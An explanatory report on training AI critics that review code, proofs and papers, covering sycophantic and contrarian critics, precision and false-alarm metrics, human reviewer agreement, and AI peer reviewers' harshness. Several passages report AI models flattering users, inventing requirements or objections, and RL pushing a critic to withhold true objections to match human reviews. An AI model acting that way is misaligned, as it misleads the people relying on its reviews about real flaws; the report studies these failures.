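# Training AI critics to find real flaws without flattery or invented objections

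## What does an AI critic do, and in what ways can it fail?

An AI critic is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is given a task and an answer to it, and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The answer can be a program, a mathematical proof or a scientific paper, and its author can be a person or another model. The full text a critic writes about one answer is a *critique*, which is made up of *objections*. Each objection is a specific claim that something is wrong, and is true or false independently of the others.

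CriticGPT is a well-documented critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024 to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its format. The critic receives a question and an answer, then quotes passages from the answer, usually several, and comments on each. In one example, the question asks for a Python function that opens only files inside a folder named `/safedir`. The answer checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quotes this check and points out that an attacker could get round it with a similarly named folder. For instance, a file in `/safedir2` would pass.

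People want critics because they can no longer reliably check long or expert AI output unaided. One reason is that wrong work can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, which in some tasks wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants still left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even in functions this short, the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

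AI can also produce work faster than people can review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. Engineers did not revert changes at a higher rate, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality, though that measure would miss slower damage. Mathematics has a similar backlog. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified, and that within days three had been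 removed because of a sign error and fourteen had been revised. An AI verifier that Liu helped build found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had missed in eleven of OpenAI's preprints.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that there will be too much AI output for humans to oversee long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that the remaining errors will tend to be ones people are bad at seeing, because training on human feedback pushes a model toward work that looks correct to human judges. Companies are already acting on the general problem. OpenAI's code-reviewing model was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,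 2025).

### Real flaws, nitpicks and false objections

A critic is only useful if its objections are true and matter. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difference with a very small program. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer is correct:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor then plants an error by changing one line:

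```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Python prints three empty lists when either function is called with n = 3. The first function builds three separate lists, but the second builds one and makes three references to it, so appending 5 to the first entry also adds it to the other two. The shared list is a real flaw for a critic to report, because almost anyone who asks for n lists wants to fill them separately.

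Another critique in the same illustration is that the function's name, `n_lists`, is not very descriptive. That may be true, but renaming the function would not make the program work any better. This is a *nitpick*, an objection that is true but too minor to be worth raising.

A *false objection* alleges a fault that does not exist in the work. One example, made up for this report, is "The function crashes when n is 0, because Python cannot multiply a list by zero." Multiplying a list by zero in Python actually gives an empty list, which is the right result when the caller asks for no lists. The false objection sounds at least as technical as the real one, and a reader who does not know Python well would have to run the code to find out that it is wrong. The wording of an objection also doesn't settle whether it is true. "This creates multiple references to the same list" is true of the second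 program but not the first, so a critic that wrote it about every list of lists would be wrong about the first program.

*Severity* is how much a fault matters to the work, and a true objection can still overstate it. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT sometimes does this. In the `/safedir` example, it also warned of "unintended vulnerabilities" because the function opened files only for reading. The length of the faulty text is a poor guide to severity. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, notes that in mathematics an important error and a harmless typo can each involve only a couple of symbols, and that models tend to confuse the two.

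Like false objections, nitpicks take up the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a correct comment about style can be worse than no comment, for instance when it points out a typo in a private research notebook.

### The sycophantic critic and the contrarian critic

A critic may miss a flaw because it lacks the ability to detect it. It may also have that ability and still give the wrong verdict, because something other than the quality of the work influences what it writes.

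A *sycophantic critic* approves of work, or softens its objections, because approval is welcome. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in general as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for many people, because the update was sycophantic. If a user who was plainly proud of the faulty `n_lists` showed it to a sycophantic critic, the critic would praise how short the code is.

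A *contrarian critic* objects because objecting is expected or rewarded. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep notes about their users, gives an example. A student who was tired of hearing that everything "looks fine" had asked for blunt criticism, and the agent had stored a note of the request. The agent then assessed a business argument. Without any note, it asserted a flaw in none of ten runs and praised the argument for wisely rejecting a false choice. With notes of this kind, it asserted a flaw in all ten runs and called the same move a straw man. A single illustrative example is weak evidence of how common the failure is, but this one isolates the cause, because only the reader's apparent wish changed.

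Asking for detail can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models short programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether each solution met its requirements. On one standard set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73%. In many of the explanations that Jin and Chen collected from five models, the model invented a requirement that the task had never stated. Complaints about style or speed were comparatively rare. GPT-4o is an old model, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones.

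Not all models lean toward fault-finding. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations, reports that eleven models wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, but also failed to object to about half of the faulty ones. This could be sycophancy, or the models could have failed to notice the false premises, and the text they produce would be the same in both cases. Telling these apart requires an experiment like the one with the notes, which keeps the work the same and varies what the reader seems to want.

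### How training shapes a critic

Training can produce both habits, depending on what it rewards. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model produces outputs, something gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a critic, the output is a critique, and the cycle repeats over many pieces of work. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down the rules of good criticism, but that is also dangerous, because if praise for bad code earns a high score, training makes such praise more common. In some fields a program can supply the score, for example by running tests on code, but most critiques have no such test.

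The usual substitute is human judgment. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare and rate several outputs for the same input. This works because judging an answer is typically quicker and easier than writing an ideal one. For CriticGPT, contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written each, and rated them on several questions, including whether a critique contained a nitpick or a fake problem. This approach is circular, because a critic is meant to make up for the limits of the same human judgment that trains it. A rater who cannot tell whether an objection is true may well reward one that sounds true. OpenAI partly addressed this by having contractors first insert errors into most of the code, so that they knew of at least one flaw a good critique should catch.

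People are also too slow and too expensive to score every critique in RL training. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score that people would give, and use its predictions as the reward. For CriticGPT, OpenAI sampled several critiques for each question and answer, collected contractors' ratings, trained a reward model to predict their overall rankings, and then trained the critic to score well with the reward model. A reward model reproduces the raters' blind spots and adds some errors of its own. If it overrates confident-sounding objections, RL will train the critic to make more of them.

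### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

We need more than one number to tell a good critic from a sycophantic or contrarian one. Suppose a critic reads 100 answers, 30 seriously flawed and 70 sound. For simplicity, suppose also that it raises at most one objection per answer, and that when it objects to a flawed answer, it names the actual flaw.

*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic finds. *Precision* is the share of its objections that are real. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound pieces of work that it objects to. Three possible critics compare as follows.

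| Critic | Flawed answers flagged (of 30) | Sound answers flagged (of 70) | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 30 | 70 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 70 |
| Discriminates | 24 | 7 | 80% | 77% | 10% | 87 |

The critic that objects to everything has perfect recall but is useless, because its objections don't help distinguish bad answers from good ones. The critic that approves everything gets 70 verdicts right, so scoring critics by correct verdicts alone would rank it far above the first, even though it finds no flaws. The third critic flags 31 answers, 24 of them correctly, for a precision of 77%.

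Precision also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If the third critic reviews 100 answers of which only 10 are flawed, and its abilities stay the same, it catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its precision drops to 8 out of 17, or 47%. A critic that looks reliable on a test set full of errors can therefore raise more false objections than correct ones when most of the work is sound.

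Real critiques contain several objections, so it matters whether one scores the overall verdict or each objection. If only the verdict counted, a critic that rejected the faulty `n_lists` solely because of the imaginary crash at n = 0 would get credit despite finding no real flaw. Scoring each objection separately avoids this. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this approach on 16 AI-written proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 distinct errors. Its verifier found 66% of those errors with 77% precision, while the baseline found 54% with 76% precision.

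Higher recall usually comes with lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks or false objections. The right balance depends on the use. For a reviewer whose comments people read, Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to gain precision, because they reasoned that the expected benefit of an objection should outweigh the effort of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. For automatic checks during training, they accept more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes.

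"False-positive rate" has at least three meanings in this literature, and two of them describe opposite mistakes. *RPCBench* uses it for the share of sound requests that draw an objection, which is the false-alarm rate defined above. The third critic in the table would score 7 out of 70, or 10%, by that measure. Jin and Chen use it for the share of buggy programs that the model *accepts*. By this definition, the same critic would score 6 out of 30, or 20%, and its false alarms would count toward the "false-negative rate" instead. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly call it a false positive when a judge endorses a wrong answer.

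Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, use a different denominator, the number of flags raised. They run AI reviewers on *clean controls*, papers with no planted error, and report the share of flags that are clearly false. Their own system raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. If each of the three was in a different paper, the system wrongly objected to one paper in five.

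## How far do expert reviewers agree on what is wrong with a paper?

An easy way to score an AI critic of scientific papers would be to compare its critique with what human experts wrote about the same paper. Journals and conferences hold huge numbers of such reviews, and some publish them. The critic would be rewarded for each objection that also appears in the human review, and would get nothing or a penalty for any other. This only makes sense if another competent expert would have raised roughly the same objections.

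Experts can disagree about a paper in three ways. They can reach different verdicts on whether to publish it, point out different faults, or contradict each other about whether a particular objection is true. Most research has looked at verdicts because journals record them in an easily counted form, but training an AI critic depends more on the individual objections.

### Agreement beyond chance

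*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 measurements of how far reviewers of the same manuscript agree, taken from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. For the 44 measurements that were correlations between ratings, the average reliability was 0.34. This means that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on, and the rest reflected disagreement. The other 26 measurements used *Cohen's kappa* and averaged 0.17.

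Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck. If two reviewers each reject most papers, they will often reject the same ones even if neither has read them. Kappa is calculated as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so it is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. An average of 0.17 means that reviewers closed about a sixth of the gap between the two.

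An experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, provides a worked example. In 2014 the conference had two separate committees judge the same submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
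| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees made the same decision on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. Committee 1 accepted 26% and Committee 2 accepted 27%. If they had chosen papers at random at those rates, they would both have accepted about 7% and both have rejected about 54%, for a chance agreement of 61%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33. That is higher than the average of 0.17 for journals. However, each NeurIPS decision combined the opinions of at least three reviewers and a chair, which should even out some individual differences.

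The correction matters a great deal for training. A critic that rejected all 166 papers without reading them would have matched Committee 1's verdict on 123 of them, as often as Committee 2 did, but its kappa would be zero. Anyone who rewarded a critic based only on raw agreement with verdicts could mistake one that rejects every paper for a human-level critic.

Kappa falls when nearly all the labels are alike, even if the reviewers are equally accurate. Suppose two reviewers label each passage of a paper as flawed or sound. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. However many passages are flawed, they will give the same label 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of passages and both are wrong on 1%. If half the passages are flawed, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are flawed, each reviewer labels 86% of passages sound, chance agreement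 rises to 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25 because there is less room to do better than chance. Most passages in most papers are sound, so a low kappa for fault-finding doesn't by itself show that the reviewers are careless.

The pooled figures probably overstate agreement. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported less agreement. In their model, going from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the expected reliability from 0.40 to 0.34. They suspect that small studies got published mainly when they found high agreement. They found no significant difference between disciplines, which counts against the idea that low agreement is peculiar to the softer sciences. It also didn't matter whether reviewers knew who the authors were.

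### Two committees, one paper

In 2021 NeurIPS repeated its experiment on a larger scale. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report duplicating a random 10% of submissions and sending the two copies to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out, only one committee recommended accepting 203 (23.0%). If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

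The disagreement looks much worse for accepted papers. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 49.5% in 2014. Random decisions would have produced about 77% in 2021, so the committees did respond to something in the papers, but half the conference programme depended on which committee read them. Rejections were more stable. In 2021, one committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected.

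The 23% rate somewhat understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%. However, some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

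To learn why the committees split, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs who had handled these papers the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. The written comments also described genuine disputes about how much a limitation mattered, and cases in which only one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

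Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

score = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

where f(i) is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, b(j) is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and e(i, j) is this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014 gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had removed general harshness, the shared part and the personal part were almost exactly equal. Cortes and Lawrence call the personal part subjective, but the model lumps together everything that reviewers don't share. A difference in taste ends up in the same term as an error that only one reviewer noticed.

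They also warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Similarly, if an AI critic agreed closely with a human review, that would show it had learned to do what reviewers do, which may not be the same as finding the flaws.

### Which faults reviewers raise

Two reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so agreement on verdicts is weak evidence of agreement on faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the individual objections in human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another reviewer of the same paper had raised. When they paired objections from different human reviewers, only 3.1% of the pairs were similar, but this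 figure is lower mainly because most pairs combine unrelated points.

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Low overlap could mean that papers have many real faults and each reviewer reports a few, or that reviewers make up many of their objections. To find out how much reviewers leave out, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts, so that they know at least some of the faults.

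Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would improve the reviews, but neither affected how many errors the reviewers caught. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, a recall of about 25%. According to Smith's (1997) *BMJ* editorial, *Peer review*, nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none.

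Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test, also at the *BMJ*. They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so recall stayed between 29% and 33%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend it.

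Between the papers, some of these reviewers received training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, while a control group received none. The training had only a slight effect on error detection. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new forms of peer review, both trained groups initially found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also led to more recommendations to reject. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, similarly concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

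These counts may understate how many errors reviewers notice, because a reviewer may notice an error and not write it down. In *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), a letter to Times Higher Education, a participant in one of the *BMJ* experiments recalled telling the editor that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three of them, and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted more. That is a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, but the researchers would have counted the remaining errors as missed. An answer key based on such a review would also omit those errors, since it can contain only what the reviewer wrote.

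The experiments also counted only how many planted errors reviewers reported, which gives an estimate of recall. They did not measure how many of the reviewers' other objections were false.

### Whether an objection is true

Reviews can have low overlap without contradicting each other. If one reviewer reports a gap in a proof and another doesn't mention the proof, the second may have missed the gap, skipped the proof, or seen the gap and thought it too small to raise. Only a reviewer who examined the proof and found it sound would disagree that the gap exists.

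The duplicated NeurIPS papers show the difference. The conference planned to accept a paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an uncorrectable error in a main result. It rejected four papers for such flaws even though one committee had recommended each of them. The simplest explanation is that the committees recommending acceptance hadn't noticed the flaws. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, so they could agree that the flaw existed and still differ over its severity.

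There is much less evidence on how often experts disagree about whether an objection is true. Bornmann and colleagues wrote in 2010 that very few studies had compared the content of reviews to find out why reviewers disagree. To find out whether objections are true, someone has to check each one against the paper, as Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists do.

Human reviews contain false objections. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) examines 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. These should be better than ordinary reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Even so, the human reviews contained incorrect claims at about three times the rate of reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. An answer key made from human reviews would therefore have wrong entries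 as well as missing ones, and a critic could earn reward by repeating an expert's mistake.

### Different expertise or missed errors?

Some researchers think a good review process should produce low agreement. Bailar, quoted by Bornmann and colleagues, considers too much agreement a sign that an editor has chosen reviewers who duplicate each other. Langfeldt argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is. An editor who sends a clinical trial to a cardiologist and a statistician hopes they will find different faults, so low overlap between their reports would be a success.

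The largest recent study, which concerns research grant applications, offers some support for this. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They had predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members, but these experts disagreed slightly more. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers, such as harshness or leniency, accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. About 24% depended on the application, and the model left 55% unexplained. The unexplained portion could include real differences in perspective, but it could also include temporary influences such as a reviewer's mood.

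Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement between reviewers is legitimate but think there can be too much. They compare reviewers to a thermometer, which is unusable if two readings taken moments apart differ by 3 °C, however good the reason. In earlier studies of grant review, the reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application.

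The missed planted errors are harder to explain by differences in expertise. A specialist in heart disease might reasonably leave a subtle statistical problem to someone else, but not biased randomisation, which undermines the whole comparison that a trial is meant to make. Yet for each of the three papers, most of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection failed to report it. Reviews probably overlap so little both because reviewers have different knowledge and because they overlook problems they are qualified to catch.

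A single review leaves out many true objections under either explanation, so the proportions don't affect the answer key, though they would matter to an editor choosing reviewers.

### Paying a critic to match a human review

Suppose a paper has nine serious flaws, and the human reviewer reports three of them, about the average in Schroter and colleagues' experiment. An AI critic reports six of the nine and nothing else. If the critic's findings are independent of the reviewer's, we should expect two of the six to match. The critic's true precision is 100%, but measured against the human review it is 33%.

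Now suppose that each match adds a point and each unmatched objection subtracts one. The critic scores 2 − 4 = −2, and would have scored higher by raising no objections. Over many papers, reinforcement learning would teach the critic to hold back true objections like the four that the reviewer happened not to raise. It would score well most reliably by learning which complaints reviewers usually make about papers of this kind and raising only those. It would learn to drop the objections that human reviewers tend to miss, which are the ones people most need an AI critic to raise.

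Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might hope. If all flaws were equally easy to spot and each reviewer independently found a third of them, three reviewers would together find about 70% and ten would find 98%. But some flaws are harder to spot than others, and if only 5% of reviewers would report a particular flaw, there is a 60% chance that none of ten will. Few papers get anywhere near ten reviews.

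Another option is to give unmatched objections no reward instead of a penalty. The critic would then not be penalized for a true objection that no human reviewer raised, but it wouldn't be penalized for inventing one either. Comparison with human reviews can't distinguish a false objection from an overlooked flaw, so each unmatched objection has to be checked against the paper.

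## Why do reviewers overstate or understate faults?

Checking an objection against the paper settles whether it is true, but not how much it matters. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), for example, four AI models reviewed a paper that had won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. All four noticed the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The reviews also raised other points, so the mismatch may not account for the whole spread.

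### Why people are harsh or lenient

One reason to overstate a fault is that harshness makes a reviewer look clever. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read excerpts from real favourable and unfavourable book reviews. The readers thought the unfavourable reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, though less likable. This held even when independent judges considered the favourable review better.

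Amabile measured how readers see critics, not whether critics exaggerate to get this effect. In Schlosser's *Posting versus Lurking* (2005), people who read someone else's negative opinion of a product lowered their own rating if they were going to post it publicly. Schlosser attributes this to worry about seeming undiscriminating. Neither study involved peer review, but reviewers who are anonymous to the authors may still want to impress the editor.

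Reviewers who want to be liked tend to understate faults. *Open peer review* (Walsh and colleagues, 2000) reports a randomised trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in which reviewers who signed their reports were more courteous and more likely to recommend publication. In the *BMJ* experiment by Godlee and colleagues, signing made no difference to how many planted errors reviewers reported. Perhaps losing anonymity changes how reviewers weigh faults more than which faults they find.

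Some reviewers are also harsher than others whatever they read. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, general harshness had a variance of 0.24, about 16% of the variation that reviewers of the same paper did not share. A conference can correct for this by estimating each reviewer's harshness and removing it from the scores. The trouble is that most reviewers score only a few papers. Suppose a reviewer's six scores average one point below what the papers deserve. The reviewer's particular opinions of those six papers would by themselves give the average a variance of 1.27 / 6, or 0.21, which is nearly as large as the 0.24 for real differences in harshness. The best estimate of this reviewer's harshness is therefore

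1 × 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21) ≈ 0.53

and the conference should add about half a point to each score, not a whole point. In practice it should add even less, because it has to estimate what the papers deserve from other reviewers' scores.

This correction doesn't fix a single misjudged objection. If a reviewer of average harshness calls a trivial gap fatal, the model has no general harshness or leniency to remove, so the low score stands. Most of the disagreement at NeurIPS was about particular papers, so most errors in judging severity are probably of this kind.

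### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group that fears it is too lenient can appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the prevailing view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member sincerely held a minority view than when a member was assigned to argue it.

The experiment measured what ideas the rest of the group thought of after hearing the dissent. It did not measure whether the dissenter's objections were true or in proportion, so it doesn't show that telling a model to attack a paper is pointless. People may discount a devil's advocate because they know the objections would have come anyway. Readers of an AI critique have the same reason to discount it if they know the prompt demanded an attack. But the prompt might also make the model look for faults it would otherwise have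 skipped. Researchers would have to test models to learn whether they find more real faults or only describe the same ones more harshly.

### Inflated scores and harsh verdicts

Studies of AI reviewers seem to disagree about whether they overstate or understate faults. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences. They prompted it to scrutinize weaknesses closely and gave it an example paper for each possible score. Its scores still averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, the model gave 479 a score of at least 5, which Zhu and colleagues count as good enough for acceptance.

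That last figure exaggerates the leniency, because ICLR's scale defined a 5 as marginally below the acceptance threshold. The model also used a narrow range of scores. For ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 on average, its scores were 2.48 points higher, but for those at 7.5 they were 0.34 points lower. A reviewer that gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 would produce the same pattern without being especially lenient toward weak ones. Some papers with very low human averages also happened to get harsh reviewers, and a second group of people would have scored them higher too.

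*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) studied ICLR reviews that people wrote with AI help. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted, and these gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. This is a much smaller effect, and a person was still responsible for each score.

*All Accept, No Reject* (2026) reports a stronger lean toward approval. On 137 manuscripts, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each approved more than 98%. GPT-5 and o3 approved close to the human rate of about 67%, but they were poor at picking the same papers as people.

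*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found the opposite. Four current models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% across models.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on 898 papers, and most gave scores above the human average. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference, whereas GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient throughout. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's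 Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers about the same scores as people did, and were harsher only on the best papers, those chosen for talks.

Even successive versions of one product can differ greatly. Guo gave twenty models the same prompt and the same 24 ICLR submissions, then counted how often each model rated a submission 3 or 4, the two ratings that favour acceptance.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings favouring acceptance |
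|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Anthropic released all five Opus versions within eight months. Guo repeated the comparison between the first version and the last, Opus 5.5, on 183 randomly chosen submissions. The share of favourable verdicts fell from 62% to 10%, with 95 verdicts changing from favourable to unfavourable and none the other way.

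The versions agreed much more about which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model to place every paper in a percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares of papers they favoured differed by 44 percentage points. Most of the change was in how good a paper had to be for the model to favour it. The comparison doesn't show why, but a change in what training rewarded is one possible cause.

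OpenAI's recent models were harsh but distinguished less between strong and weak papers. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of the 24 submissions a 2. It also gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that it did not recognise.

### Does a published paper need no revision?

Hamroun interprets the harsh verdicts as low specificity, meaning that the models wrongly judged papers to need revision. This interpretation holds only if papers accepted by a good journal have no serious faults.

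Some of Hamroun's 605 harsh verdicts could well have been right, because reviewers often miss real errors. In the *BMJ* experiments, they reported only about a third of the major errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions a machine learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to redo some of the calculations in 111 published papers on computational physics and raised serious concerns about some 40% of the papers. Those concerns are not proven errors, and physics may differ from medicine. The same paper puts the retraction rate at about 20 in every 10,000 papers for 2022, but this is weak evidence that published papers are sound, since journals rarely retract a paper just because it needed more revision.

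One point in favour of Hamroun's reading is that the models assessed the finished articles, which authors had normally already revised to satisfy reviewers. Asking for major revision at that stage is a stronger complaint than asking for it on a first draft.

The spread between the models is harder to dismiss. The harshest recommended major revision or rejection for all 200 articles and the most lenient for 35, so they gave opposite verdicts on 165. If each article either needed major revision or didn't, one of the two models was wrong about each of those 165. If half the articles needed it, the harshest model was wrong about the 100 that didn't, and the most lenient missed at least 65 of the 100 that did. The harshest model's verdicts were also useless for telling articles apart, because they were all the same.

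Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. A model can miss the planted flaw and still recommend rejection, because its verdict may rest on other objections. We can't tell from verdict counts whether those objections are false, true but overstated, or true and as serious as the model claimed.

### A long list of faults beside a generous score

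A critic's written comments can be harsher or milder than its score. To separate the two, Guo deleted every score and every sentence about acceptance from Opus 4.6's and Opus 5.5's reviews of 79 papers. Each model then rated the remaining text in a fresh session without seeing the paper.

Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance for 65% of the papers in its original reviews, but only 28% when it rated its own critiques. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%. Opus 4.6's critiques therefore sounded much more negative, by its own standards, than the scores it attached to them.

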